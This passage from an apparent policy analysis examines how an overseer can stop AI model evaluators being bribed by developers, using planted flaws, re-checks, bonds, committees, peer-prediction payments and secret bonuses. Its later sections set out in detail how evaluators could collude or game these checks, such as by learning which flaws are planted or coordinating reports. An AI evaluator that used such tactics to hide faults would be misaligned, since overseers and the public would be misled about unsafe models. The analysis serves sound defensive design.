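In the invented example, the developer has 30 million to spend on bribes, or 15 million for each of two evaluators. If exposing a liar earns 16 million, an evaluator that expects the other to lie earns more by telling the truth. If it expects the other to tell the truth, it also does better by being honest, as long as the penalty for lying exceeds the bribe. Both therefore report honestly, but every evaluation costs twice as much.

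To save money, the principal might send the second supervisor only some of the time. Kofman and Lawarrée found that a larger penalty may not make up for the lower chance of a check. If each supervisor expects the other to accept a bribe, neither expects to face the penalty, so its size doesn't matter. Always telling the second supervisor that it is second does not help either. The second supervisor then knows that the first one lied and demands a bribe as large as the reward, but the agent can afford this because it needs to pay the first one almost nothing.

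Their solution is to tell the second supervisor its position only some of the time, without letting the agent know when. Suppose the overseer re-checks 80% of clean reports and tells half of the second evaluators that they are second. It offers them 26 million for exposing a liar, and the liar loses 20 million. Suppose also that a dollar paid as a bribe is worth a full dollar to the evaluator who takes it, as in the article, and that the developer loses only its pass if the deal fails.

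An evaluator that hasn't learned its position could earn the reward by refusing the bribe if it is second, and could be exposed by an informed second evaluator if it is first, so it wants a bribe of at least 13.1 million. The developer can afford only 12.9 million, because it may have to pay twice and may still lose the pass if it meets an informed evaluator. A bribe large enough to satisfy informed evaluators as well would cost more than the pass is worth. The scheme therefore works, but by a narrow margin and with a re-check rate that many overseers would find too expensive. If they re-checked half of clean reports instead, the penalty for lying would have to exceed 64 million.

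The scheme has other weaknesses. The two evaluators must not communicate, and Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion is more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. They consider it reasonable to rule out communication when the principal has a large pool of supervisors, but an AI overseer has no such pool. The scheme also requires hard evidence.

It could still be useful where secrecy limits who can check. Kofman and Lawarrée give the example of the US tax service, whose agents may not release tax returns outside the Treasury. A congressional committee investigating bribery and cover-ups by the service's senior managers therefore struggled to find outsiders who could help. AI overseers face a similar difficulty with tests that reveal how to make a weapon or how a company trains its models.

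### Rahman's secret violations

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) avoids an endless series of checkers by giving the overseer some of the answers in advance. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2012. In Rahman's opening example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. Ann can't see whether Bob does the work. If she pays him a fixed wage, he can skip it, and if she pays him for finding a mismatch, he can invent one.

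Instead, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which night it is, so he has to count the money to find out which report will earn his wage.

The same contract could give an AI evaluator a reason to do the tests. Suppose proper testing costs the evaluator 1 million, and the overseer secretly plants a flaw in one evaluation out of ten. The overseer pays 10 million for reporting a planted flaw, 1.11 million for correctly reporting none, and nothing for a wrong answer. An evaluator that skips the tests earns 1 million on average, whether it always reports a clean result or always reports a flaw. One that does the tests earns 2 million on average and also keeps 1 million after costs, so slightly higher payments would make honest work the best choice.

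Planting fewer flaws saves effort but requires larger rewards. If one evaluation in a hundred contained a planted flaw, the reward for catching it would have to be 100 million. Rahman acknowledges that payments may have a practical limit, which would limit how rare planted flaws can be.

Inspectors already use versions of this idea. Rahman mentions that the US airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on its screeners' displays, and that police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand in the wallets. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, mixes in images of known quality.

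In an earlier draft, Rahman (2009) concluded that, in effect, "nobody needs to monitor the monitor," so an endless series of monitors is unnecessary. If the monitor takes a short cut that changes what it reports in some situation, the principal can create that situation and penalise the wrong answer. If the short cut never changes the reports, whatever the workers do, it detects their misconduct just as well as the original method. For example, an AI evaluator that skips half its tests but catches every kind of planted flaw has found a more efficient way to test.

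For AI evaluators, this depends on the planted flaws resembling real ones. If the overseer always plants the same kind of flaw, evaluators will learn to look for that kind and neglect the rest. Ann's contract also needs a change because, under its literal terms, Bob would not be paid for reporting that a waiter stole from the till on a night when Ann took nothing. An AI overseer should reward evaluators for any fault that a re-check confirms, planted or not.

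### Planted cases and the developer who knows about them

A *planted case* is a flaw or test item whose true answer the overseer already knows. In a test of biological risk, the overseer could occasionally replace the developer's model with one trained to give detailed instructions for making a fictitious pathogen. In a review of safety practices, it could add a false incident report to the file and see whether the evaluator notices that nobody followed it up. A planted case can be harmless, as in both examples, as long as the evaluator can't tell it was planted.

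Planted cases can deter bribery as well as laziness. Suppose that, out of 40 evaluations, four contain a planted flaw and nine others contain a real one. An evaluator that finds and hides every flaw will hide four that the overseer knows about. A developer that doesn't know which flaws are planted would gain 270 million by bribing the evaluator (30 million in each of the nine real cases) but lose 400 million (100 million in each of the four planted ones), so it is better off offering no bribes.

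Even a few planted flaws are effective because the only evaluations that matter to a dishonest evaluator are those in which it finds something to hide. With four planted flaws in 40 evaluations, the chance of meeting one in any given evaluation is 10%, but almost a third of all the flaws are planted.

The calculation assumes that the overseer can punish the developer, but a missed planted flaw may show only that the evaluator lied or was careless, not that it took a bribe. If only the evaluator faces a penalty, it loses 80 million over the four planted flaws, while the developer's 270 million, paid as bribes, would be worth 135 million to the evaluator. The overseer would then need to add a bonus of a little over 4 million for each flaw the evaluator reports.

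Planted flaws stop protecting the overseer if the developer tells the evaluator which ones they are. The evaluator can then report the four planted flaws, hide the nine real ones and still have a perfect record. This leaves the overseer worse off than with no planted flaws, because it now has a reason to trust a corrupt evaluator. A developer that knows which flaws are planted doesn't need to reveal the list. It will offer money only for hiding real flaws, so the evaluator can infer from an offer that the flaw is safe to hide.

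Rahman acknowledges this weakness. In his main example, the principal usually tells a worker called Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to shirk, and pays a monitor called Robinson for correctly reporting whether Friday worked. The two could avoid all effort if Friday told Robinson his instructions. Rahman proposes different payments that remove Friday's reason to share his instructions for free, but says no payments can stop Robinson from buying this information.

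He thinks a second worker can solve this problem. The principal sometimes tells one of the two to shirk, but never both. If Robinson is wrong about one worker, he pays a penalty to the other. Payments among the three add up to zero, so they can't take money from the principal by agreeing on what to report. Copying this arrangement would mean testing two developers together and paying one when the evaluator made a mistake about the other. Rival AI companies might accept this, but each would then have a reason to mislead the evaluator.

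A simpler precaution is to keep the developer from knowing about the planted case. If the evaluator tests a model remotely through a server that the overseer controls, the overseer can switch models without telling either party. But a convincing substitute for the newest model would be difficult to make, and an evaluator that recognises the substitute can report honestly on that test and take bribes on the others. Planted cases are even harder to use with evaluators who work inside the company, because its employees would probably have to help plant the false evidence.

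The people who prepare the plants also know which ones are false. In the example, that knowledge could be worth up to 270 million to the developer, so the overseer should limit it to as few people as possible.

### The bodies that license evaluators

The best-known model for an upper layer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. An accounting firm must register with the board before auditing a public company. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, examining their files on selected audits. It can fine a firm, suspend it or revoke its registration. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, appoints the board's members and can overturn its sanctions.

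A similar body for AI could increase the evaluator's loss from exposure without demanding money that a small evaluator doesn't have. If suspension cost the evaluator the fees from 30 evaluations instead of 10, its loss on exposure would rise from 20 million to 60 million, and the bonus needed to stop a bribe would fall from 8 million to 4 million. But if only three organisations can test an advanced model, suspending one removes a third of the supply, so evaluators may doubt that the overseer would do it.

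The PCAOB's history also shows how valuable advance knowledge of a check can be. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges that included altering past audit work after obtaining confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG got the information through former board employees it had hired. Inspecting files takes fewer resources than repeating the tests, but a firm with time to tidy its files can make the inspection useless.

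Several American states have begun to regulate *independent verification organisations*, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, California adopted the first framework for classifying and regulating them, SB 813, in September 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency designates organisations that show they have expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations must have this designation by 2028 to act as verifiers, but developers do not have to use one. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

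Illinois took the opposite approach to California, which will designate verifiers that nobody has to hire. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI to undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks by qualified professionals, starting in 2028. A complete scheme would need both designated verifiers and mandatory audits.

The paper describes how an evaluator enters the market under these laws, but it doesn't mention anyone who could inspect an evaluator's files, suspend it or fine it. An agency that grants designations may also be able to withdraw them. These powers matter more for deterring bribery than the entry test does, because an organisation can be expert and independent when it applies and still take a bribe for a favourable report three years later. Registration lets the state identify auditors, but it won't deter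 a dishonest auditor unless the state can remove it from the register.

Proposals elsewhere would give licensing power to different bodies. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for organisations that can show sound methods and independence from the AI industry. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give the main licensing role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Under the FRONTIER Act, licences would come through the Department of Commerce, and assessments would take place every six months. Assessments every six months would produce more reports for an overseer to check than annual ones, but the developer and its evaluator would also have more chances to build the lasting relationship that secret deals depend on.

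*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends an oversight body that decides which organisations qualify and keeps checking that they still do. The body could be part of a regulatory agency or stand alone. But many of the bills acknowledge a lack of standards for assessing AI tools or the verifiers themselves, so an overseer would struggle to suspend an evaluator for using a poor method when experts don't agree on a good one. It could act more confidently against an evaluator that claimed to have run tests it had skipped, or that repeatedly missed planted flaws.

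### Capture of the overseer

An upper layer gives the developer another party to influence. If one official decides which reports to re-check, the developer can ignore the checkers and pay the official to leave its report off the list. The undeserved pass is worth $30 million, or 150 years of pay for an official earning $200,000 a year. A public lottery after the evaluators have filed their reports would take this decision away from the official. The lottery could still give more valuable passes a higher chance of selection.

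Other pressures on officials may be a greater danger than bribery. Officials may hope to work for a developer later, or depend on its staff to explain the technology. They may also hesitate to expose a failing evaluator they licensed, because the failure would reflect badly on them. Having separate bodies license and re-check evaluators would reduce that reluctance, though the two bodies would need to share information and might blame each other for mistakes.

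*Key Institutional Considerations* warns that laws requiring verification can leave oversight open to capture if the institutions are poorly designed. It proposes that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent verification, such as how severe and reversible the possible harm is, and that verifiers be required to apply them consistently. This would make it harder for a verifier to exempt a developer it is friendly with, but the industry could still persuade lawmakers to write weak criteria.

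The overseer can also have a reason to cheat. Rahman points out that if the monitor were in charge and had to pay the worker himself, he would never confirm that the worker had done the job. An overseer that owes 10 million for each planted flaw an evaluator catches would be similarly tempted to deny planting it. The overseer could deposit a sealed list of the planted flaws with a court before the evaluation begins. The evaluator could then prove that it had earned the reward, and the overseer could prove that the evaluator had missed a flaw.

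## Using several evaluators on the same system

An overseer can also have several evaluators test the same system in parallel and grant a pass only if enough of them approve. A developer with a dangerous model then has to bribe several evaluators instead of one.

In the invented example, the developer would pay up to 20 million for a false pass, and each evaluator wants at least 4 million. If five evaluators must all approve, the bribes cost at least 20 million and the developer breaks even at best. Requiring a sixth approval raises the minimum cost to 24 million, so bribery loses money.

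This assumes that one re-check of a false pass exposes everyone who approved it, which keeps the chance of exposure at 10%. If the overseer instead selected each report independently, with a 10% chance of a re-check, at least one of five false reports would be exposed 41% of the time, and the developer would have no reason to bribe anyone. However, the overseer would pay for five times as many re-checks.

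### How many approvals to require

Requiring unanimous approval also blocks some acceptable models. Suppose each evaluator independently fails an acceptable model 5% of the time. With five evaluators, the rule blocks about 23% of acceptable models. If the overseer instead hires seven evaluators and requires five approvals, an acceptable model is blocked only when at least three evaluators make a mistake, which happens about 0.4% of the time. The developer would still have to bribe five evaluators, but fees rise from 10 million to 14 million.

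| Approvals required | Cost of the bribes (invented, $ million) | Evaluators' fees (invented, $ million) | Acceptable models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 12 | 6 | 14% |
| 5 of 5 | 20 | 10 | 23% |
| 5 of 7 | 20 | 14 | 0.4% |
| 6 of 8 | 24 | 16 | 0.6% |

A developer that buys approval from five of seven evaluators leaves the other two free to report the fault, but an overseer that only counts votes ignores their evidence. If any adverse report triggered an honest re-check, the developer would have to bribe all seven, at a cost of 28 million. At least one of the seven would raise a false alarm on about 30% of acceptable models, but this would lead to a re-check, not a refusal. If a re-check costs 2 million, that adds an average of 0.6 million for each acceptable model.

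Using several evaluators can also make a bonus for reporting failures safer. With one evaluator, stopping bribery took a bonus of 8 million, but any bonus above 2 million made it profitable to invent a failure. With three evaluators who must all approve, a bonus of 1.4 million each is enough to stop bribery. A developer would then have to pay each evaluator a bribe of 6.8 million, or 20.4 million in total, and no evaluator gains by inventing a failure. If one model in four deserves an adverse report, fees and bonuses come to about 7 million per evaluation, half the cost of seven evaluators without bonuses. However, three evaluators who can each veto a model together hold back 14% of acceptable models, so developers would need a way to appeal.

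All these figures assume that the developer has to bribe each evaluator separately. If one firm secretly controls three of the five evaluators and would lose only 20 million in total if exposed, it will sell all three approvals for 4 million. Bribing all five then costs 12 million. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) points out that someone who controls several identities doesn't need side payments between them, because only their combined payoff matters. An overseer should therefore check who owns and funds the evaluators before counting their approvals.

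The figures also assume that honest evaluators always find the fault. If each has a one-in-five chance of missing it, on average one of the five will pass the model by mistake. The developer then needs only four bribes, for 16 million, and makes a profit. If the evaluators share a weakness, they may all miss the fault, and the developer needs no bribes.

Adding another evaluator can weaken a scheme if the overseer doesn't also raise the number of approvals required. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which software agents hire and pay one another, reports a test in which language models judged 120 answers that people had already scored. People had rated 72 of them below the required standard. When two models both had to approve, 17 of the 72 got through. Adding a third model cut this to 13 if all three had to approve, but raised it to 34 if two approvals were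 enough.

### Random committees with money at stake

A *bond* is money that an evaluator deposits in advance and loses if its report turns out to be false. Sun and colleagues calculate how large the bond must be in systems where a customer's payment sits in escrow, an account that releases the money once evaluators approve the work. Without a bond, an evaluator risks only its future income. An evaluator with a newly created identity has almost no future income to lose, however much money is in escrow.

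In their model, a random draw selects a committee from evaluators who have posted a bond b, and the money goes out if t of them approve. Each false approval has a probability of at least q of costing the evaluator its bond, so a bribed evaluator wants at least q·b. A false pass needs at least t such approvals and therefore costs at least t·q·b. An attacker who would gain g from the pass has no reason to try if

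b > g / (t·q).

With a gain of 30 million, five approvals and a one-in-ten chance of exposure, each evaluator would need a bond of more than 60 million. That is three times the break-even loss of 20 million calculated above for five bribes. The bond is larger because Sun and colleagues count a bribed dollar at its full value and leave out the developer's own penalty. But their result holds even if the evaluators' votes are correlated, or if the developer has set up evaluators of its own, provided it had to fund their bonds before the draw.

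Few evaluators could post a bond of 60 million, and they would need a separate one for every evaluation in progress. Raising the chance of exposure to 50% cuts the required bond to 12 million. Sun and colleagues stress that a bigger bond doesn't create any chance that the evaluator will lose it. Forfeiture requires evidence of misconduct, which may not exist when the question is a matter of judgement.

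The random draw helps only if the pool is large. If a developer has befriended eight evaluators out of 20, a committee of five will consist entirely of its friends in 0.4% of draws. But if only seven organisations can test an advanced model and the committee has seven seats, every draw will select the same seven.

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a scheme of this kind, called SIGIL, in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*. It checks "skills", which are packages of instructions and software tools that AI agents load, before the skills enter a public registry. At least five auditors deposit tokens to take on each skill, examine it by whatever method they choose, and vote "safe" or "unsafe" or abstain. Each vote counts in proportion to the auditor's reputation, which starts at 100 and can reach 1,000. The skill passes if "safe" votes carry at least 60% of the weight. Deposits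 don't add weight, so an attacker can't buy a majority just by depositing more tokens.

Auditors who vote with the outcome earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose twice the standard reward. If later evidence leads to a second audit that reverses the decision, the auditors who approved the skill lose money, with 40% going to the dissenters and 30% to whoever brought the evidence.

Shen and colleagues analyse one auditor facing a developer with a malicious skill. An honest vote earns the reward R, while a false vote earns the bribe minus the penalty S. They assume a rational developer offers a bribe smaller than S, so a false vote always loses money and the auditor does better by voting honestly.

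This result is weaker than it seems, because the analysis assumes that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully. If they do, one bought vote changes nothing, so no developer would want it. The cap on the bribe is also hard to justify, because the penalty depends on the price of the audit, not on what the pass is worth. In the invented example, twice the evaluator's fee would be 4 million, while the pass is worth 30 million.

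Shen and colleagues also simulated 600 rounds with 20 auditors, five of them malicious. Each auditor began with 100 credits, and five of the 20 took part in each round. Auditors earned 0.56 credits for a correct vote and lost 1.12 for a wrong one. Those who always voted honestly finished with about 189 credits, and those who were right 80% of the time had about 148. Auditors who voted correctly only 30% of the time lost all their credits, while a stealthier group that cheated in half its rounds fell to about 35.

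The simulation shows that habitual liars go broke if lying earns them nothing elsewhere, but it doesn't include bribes. With a bribe of 2 credits per false vote, a liar would gain 0.88 credits, compared with 0.56 for an honest vote. Random selection can also give liars a majority. If five of 20 auditors were malicious, they would fill at least three of the five seats in about 7% of draws.

### When the vote decides who lied

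If three of five SIGIL auditors with equal reputations approve a malicious skill, their votes total exactly 60%, which is enough for it to pass. At the simulation's rates, the three liars earn 0.56 credits each on top of any bribe, and the two honest auditors lose 1.12 each. If a second audit later proves the honest auditors right, they split 40% of the liars' penalties and get 0.67 credits each, which is less than they lost. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that dissenters may not recover their full loss in money, and give them a reputation bonus as well.

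An auditor who expects to be outvoted therefore does better to join the majority or abstain. A developer can exploit this by, for example, offering every auditor 1.7 credits for a "safe" vote, payable only if the skill is rejected. An auditor who votes "safe" then earns 0.56 if the skill passes and 0.58 if it doesn't. One who votes "unsafe" loses 1.12 if the skill passes and earns 0.56 if it doesn't. Voting "safe" is better either way, so unless the prospect of a second audit deters them, all the auditors do it, the skill passes and the developer owes nothing.

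Some schemes go further and let the vote determine evaluators' future influence. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company DGrid AI, describes a scheme that pays evaluators according to how close their scores are to the group's. Suppose an AI system's answer deserves 3 out of 10, but three of five evaluators agree to give it 9. The median is 9, so the liars get full marks for accuracy, while the two honest evaluators, who gave it 3, get 0.4 out of 1. A version of the scheme that weights evaluators by how close their past scores were to the group's would then give the liars more influence next time.

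Tian and colleagues found that taking the median or dropping extreme scores resisted manipulation better than simple averaging. Neither method helps when most evaluators are wrong, which can happen without bribery. On some tasks, certain evaluators in the study tended to score worse answers higher. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, notes that majority voting also discourages people with a minority view from reporting honestly.

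An overseer can avoid most of this by letting the vote decide whether the model passes now and an honest re-check decide which evaluators keep their bonds. An evaluator that is alone in reporting a real fault then keeps its bond even if the others outvote it.

### Rewarding the first colluder to defect

An overseer can also make betrayal profitable, as Kofman and Lawarrée did by rewarding a supervisor who exposed another's lie. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) presents such a scheme for a client that pays two cloud computing companies to do the same calculation. The client accepts the answers if they match, so the companies could skip the work and submit the same made-up answer.

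Under what Dong and colleagues call the Prisoner's contract, each company pays a deposit d. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the calculation for a fee ch. A company that cheated loses its deposit. An honest one gets its normal fee w and also the cheat's deposit, less the cost of the third party. If doing the work costs c, betraying a partner who cheats pays better than cheating alongside it when

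d > c + ch.

Suppose two AI evaluators under this contract each receive a fee of 2 million, honest work costs each of them 1 million, and the third party charges 5 million. The deposit must then exceed 6 million. With a deposit of 7 million, an evaluator that cheats along with its partner earns 2 million. If it instead submits the right answer while its partner cheats, it earns 2 − 1 + 7 − 5 = 3 million. Each expects the other to betray it, so both do the work.

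The colluders can respond with a private contract of their own. One of them, the ringleader, pays the other a bribe b, and each puts up a second deposit t that it loses if it breaks the deal. Two conditions make the deal hold:

b < c and t > (w − c + d − ch) + d − b.

The bribe must be smaller than the cost of honest work, or the ringleader would save nothing. The private deposit must be large enough that each party sticks to the agreed lie even if it expects the other to back out. With a bribe of 0.5 million, the private deposit must exceed 9.5 million. If each party deposits 10 million, a traitor who would have earned 3 million now loses 7 million. Both parties also earn more by colluding than the 1 million honest work would bring.

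No court would enforce such a deal, but a *smart contract* could, because it is a program on a shared public ledger that holds the parties' money and pays it out automatically when set conditions are met. Smart contracts therefore make Tirole's assumption of enforceable secret deals more realistic.

Dong and colleagues counter collusion with a Traitor's contract, which forgives the first party to report it. The informer tells the client before signing the colluders' deal. It then submits the agreed false answer, to keep the deposit it made under that deal, and separately gives the client the true answer. The client calls in the third party, repays the deposit the informer lost by submitting the false answer, and adds a reward.

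With the figures above, the informer ends up with 3.5 million, compared with 2.5 million for staying loyal, and the ringleader loses 7.5 million. A ringleader who foresees this never proposes the deal. A false accuser loses money, because an informer must put up the third party's fee of 5 million and doesn't get it back if nobody cheated.

Dong and colleagues argue that colluders would gain nothing from another counter-contract, because once the third party steps in, each party's treatment depends only on whether it cheated. This may be too optimistic. The client normally accepts matching answers, so the ringleader can tell from a dispute over them that its partner talked. A harsher private contract could require the partner to forfeit its deposit whenever matching answers were disputed. The overseer could protect informers by randomly re-checking some matching reports.

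Using this scheme for AI evaluation raises two further problems. Dong and colleagues assume that the calculation has a single right answer, but many questions about an AI model don't have one. The contract also doesn't distinguish mistakes from fraud, so an honest evaluator that turned out to be wrong would lose 7 million.

They also assume that nobody outside the contract offers bribes, and suggest larger deposits if somebody does. In the invented example, the developer could split its 30 million between the two evaluators. Each would receive 15 million, which it values at 7.5 million, so the deposit under the Prisoner's contract would have to exceed 13.5 million instead of 6 million. This is still far less than the 60 million bond calculated earlier, because each evaluator now has a partner with a reason to expose it. But the contract depends on a third party that nobody can bribe.

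### Paying for agreement

Sometimes no third party can determine which reports are true, or checking every report would cost too much. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules for such cases. The overseer pays each evaluator according to how its reports compare with another evaluator's, without knowing which reports are true.

The simplest version pays evaluators whenever they agree. Two evaluators who pass every system therefore collect the maximum without running a test. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that even honest evaluators can drift into this. In its example, people see a quality score on a continuous scale centred on zero and are told to report "high" if it is above 0.1. Someone who sees 0.11 knows her reading contains some error, so she estimates only a 48% chance that her peer also saw more than 0.1. She does better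 to report "low". If others do the same, the effective cutoff rises to perhaps 0.13, then 0.16, until everybody reports "low" whatever they see. If the scores measured danger instead of quality, every model would pass.

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a remedy that pays evaluators when their reports on the same item agree and deducts when their reports on unrelated items agree. Suppose two evaluators each classify 400 test scenarios as "pass" or "fail". For each scenario, an evaluator earns a point if the two reports match. The overseer then randomly picks two other scenarios and deducts a point if the first evaluator's report on one matches the second evaluator's report on the other.

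Evaluators that always report "pass" agree on every shared scenario and on every pair of unrelated scenarios, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. An evaluator that does this alone also earns nothing. If its honest partner passes 66% of scenarios, their reports will match 66% of the time on both shared and unrelated scenarios.

Honest testing earns an evaluator more than it costs. Suppose 30% of scenarios reveal dangerous behaviour and each of two evaluators classifies 90% of scenarios correctly, making mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of shared scenarios but on only 55% of unrelated pairs. Each earns the difference, about 0.27 points per scenario. At $10,000 a point, each earns $1.08 million from 400 scenarios, which just covers testing costs of $1 million.

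This version handles only two possible answers and requires honest reports to agree more often than they would by chance. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended it to more answers. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no evaluator gains by departing alone. Under the paper's rule, no equilibrium pays more than telling the truth, and reporting without looking at the task pays less. The overseer has to know how honest answers relate to each other or learn this from many tasks. Kong's later method doesn't require this knowledge and can work with as few as four tasks when the answers are pass or fail. It assumes that all the tasks look alike in advance and that each evaluator treats them all the same way.

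Overseers also lose some control over standards. Frongillo and colleagues find that when people see finer differences than they can report, subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks makes blind agreement unstable. But often only one cutoff between the two answers is then stable, and the overseer can't choose it. If a regulator wanted evaluators to fail a model for giving an attacker slight help, the evaluators might settle on a more lenient standard.

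Some evidence also suggests that people don't respond to these payments as the theory predicts. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, describe an experiment by Gao and others on Mechanical Turk in which participants told the truth more often for a flat payment than under peer prediction. The task took almost no effort, though, and nobody told participants that honesty was a good strategy, so professional evaluators might behave differently.

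### What agreement payments cannot stop

Evaluators who coordinate can beat the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule without testing anything. Suppose they agree to pass every even-numbered scenario and fail every odd-numbered one. They always match on shared scenarios and match on half of the unrelated pairs, so each earns 0.5 points per scenario. That comes to $2 million, almost twice what honest testing pays. The guarantees for these rules don't cover this trick because they assume that reports depend only on what evaluators observe about the answer. Randomly renumbering the scenarios for each evaluator would defeat this plan, but they could use the first word of each scenario instead.

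The evaluators could also swap the labels, reporting "pass" for every failure and "fail" for every pass. Kong and colleagues note that the rule has a dishonest equilibrium that pays as much as honesty. An overseer would probably notice that every harmless scenario had failed, but only if it looked at the scenarios.

Researchers have tried to design payments that groups can't exploit. *It Takes Two* (2024) looks for ways to pay people who verify blockchain transactions so that no group can raise its combined income by colluding, even with side payments. It reports a series of difficulties with the stronger goal of finding rules that still work when colluders also share what they have seen. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* calls a rule that deters every possible coalition "trivially impossible". If everyone can collude and compensate anyone tempted to leave, the overseer has no honest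 report to check theirs against.

A more modest approach is to limit who can affect whose pay. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey, describes dividing reviewers into groups so that each reviewer's reports affect only reviewers in other groups. Reviewers in the same group then can't reward each other, though those in different groups still can. The survey concludes that preventing all collusion is probably impossible and that, at a minimum, a payment rule shouldn't encourage it. Dividing evaluators this way would offer little protection with only a handful of AI evaluators who all know each other.

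An outside bribe is even harder to stop, because the developer needs to hide only the worst finding. In the example with 400 scenarios, an evaluator that changes one "fail" to "pass" loses about $8,000 on average if its partner is honest, which the developer can easily cover. To close the $8 million gap calculated earlier, the overseer would have to raise the payments about a thousandfold, to more than $1 billion per evaluator. Even then, the developer could bribe both evaluators to report the same false result, and the overseer would pay them for agreeing.

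## Keeping developer and evaluator uncertain of each other

A developer that wants to buy an evaluator's silence has to decide how much to offer. If it knows what the evaluator would lose by keeping quiet, it can offer slightly more than that. If it doesn't know, it may offer too little and be refused, or pay far more than necessary. As shown earlier, an evaluator that doesn't know what a pass is worth to the developer has the same problem. An overseer can deliberately create this uncertainty.

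### A bonus that only the evaluator knows

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models an inspector who loses her wage if the overseer catches her hiding a crime. The overseer sets that wage at random and tells only her the amount. A secret bonus for adverse reports has the same effect.

In a simplified version of the invented example, an adverse report costs the developer 20 million, the evaluator values a bribe at its full amount, and nobody exposes the deal later. If everyone knows that the bonus is 10 million, the developer buys silence for 10 million. If the overseer instead draws the bonus uniformly from 0 to 20 million, the average bonus is still 10 million, and so is the developer's best offer. But the evaluator refuses that offer when the bonus is larger, which happens half the time. The developer then pays 10 million half the time and loses 20 million to the adverse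 report the other half, for an expected loss of 15 million.

The extra 5 million can change how the developer builds its model. If proper safety work costs 12 million, a developer facing the known bonus would rather skip it and pay 10 million for silence. Under the secret bonus, skipping the work costs 15 million on average, so the developer does it.

Secrecy can also save the overseer money. Suppose the safety work costs 10 million. If the developer knows the evaluator's bonus, that bonus must be 10 million to make the developer do the work. The overseer could instead secretly promise 10 million to half the evaluators and nothing to the rest. A token bribe would then win over only the half who were promised nothing, leaving the developer with an expected loss of 10 million. A bribe large enough to win over everyone would also cost 10 million. Neither option is cheaper for the developer than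 the safety work, and the average bonus falls to 5 million.

The cheapest scheme that Ortner and Chassang derive makes the developer's expected loss the same whatever it offers. If an adverse report costs the developer H and skipping the work saves it s, the share of evaluators with a bonus of x or less should be

(H − s) / (H − x), for x between 0 and s.

With H = 20 and s = 10, the average bonus falls to about 3.1 million.

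The two-level version resembles Ampscam, a New York police operation in which officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who couldn't tell officers from real inspectors risked arrest with every small bribe.

Like any large bonus, a secret one can tempt the evaluator to make up a failure. Ortner and Chassang also worry that evaluators will think unequal pay unfair, and suggest varying scrutiny instead. In the invented example, the overseer could privately tell half the evaluators that it will re-check 50% of their clean reports, and the other half that it will re-check none. If exposure costs an evaluator 20 million, a false clean report would cost an average of 10 million in the first group and nothing in the second, as in the two-level bonus scheme. But an evaluator that knows nobody will re-check its work can also skip the tests,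 so the lower rate should stay above zero.

The scheme is weaker if the developer can approach the evaluator before deciding whether to do the safety work. The developer can then offer a token bribe, skip the work if the evaluator accepts, and do it if the evaluator refuses. The two-level bonus, which would otherwise prevent all the neglect, then prevents only half of it. In an online appendix, Ortner and Chassang let inspectors report failed bribe attempts, for which the overseer imposes a small fine. Embedded evaluators are especially exposed to early approaches because they meet the developer's staff long before they write a report.

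### When secrecy helps the developer

The 5 million gain is for a case where the developer knows everything about the evaluator except the bonus. In practice, evaluators also differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and a developer can't observe this directly.

Suppose this reluctance is worth anywhere from 0 to 20 million, spread evenly among evaluators. With a known bonus of 10 million, the developer's best offer is 15 million. Only a quarter of evaluators accept, so the developer expects to lose 18.75 million. With the secret bonus drawn from 0 to 20 million, its best offer is about 13.3 million, 22% accept, and its expected loss is about 18.5 million. The secret bonus now slightly helps the developer, because some reluctant evaluators draw a low bonus and become affordable to bribe.

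Ortner and Chassang show that random bonuses work better than a fixed bonus with the same average if most evaluators have little reluctance and strong reluctance becomes steadily rarer. If strong reluctance is more common than weak reluctance, a fixed bonus works better. Some random scheme is also sure to help if the developer's best bribe under the fixed bonus is no more than half of what an adverse report would cost it. The bribe of 10 million in the first example meets this condition, but the bribe of 15 million in the second does not.

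An overseer seldom knows any of these quantities and can't infer them from the number of adverse reports, which could fall because developers are building safer models or because they are bribing evaluators more successfully. Ortner and Chassang cite a study of India by Iyer and others in which reported crimes against women rose as more women entered local government, while actual crime fell.

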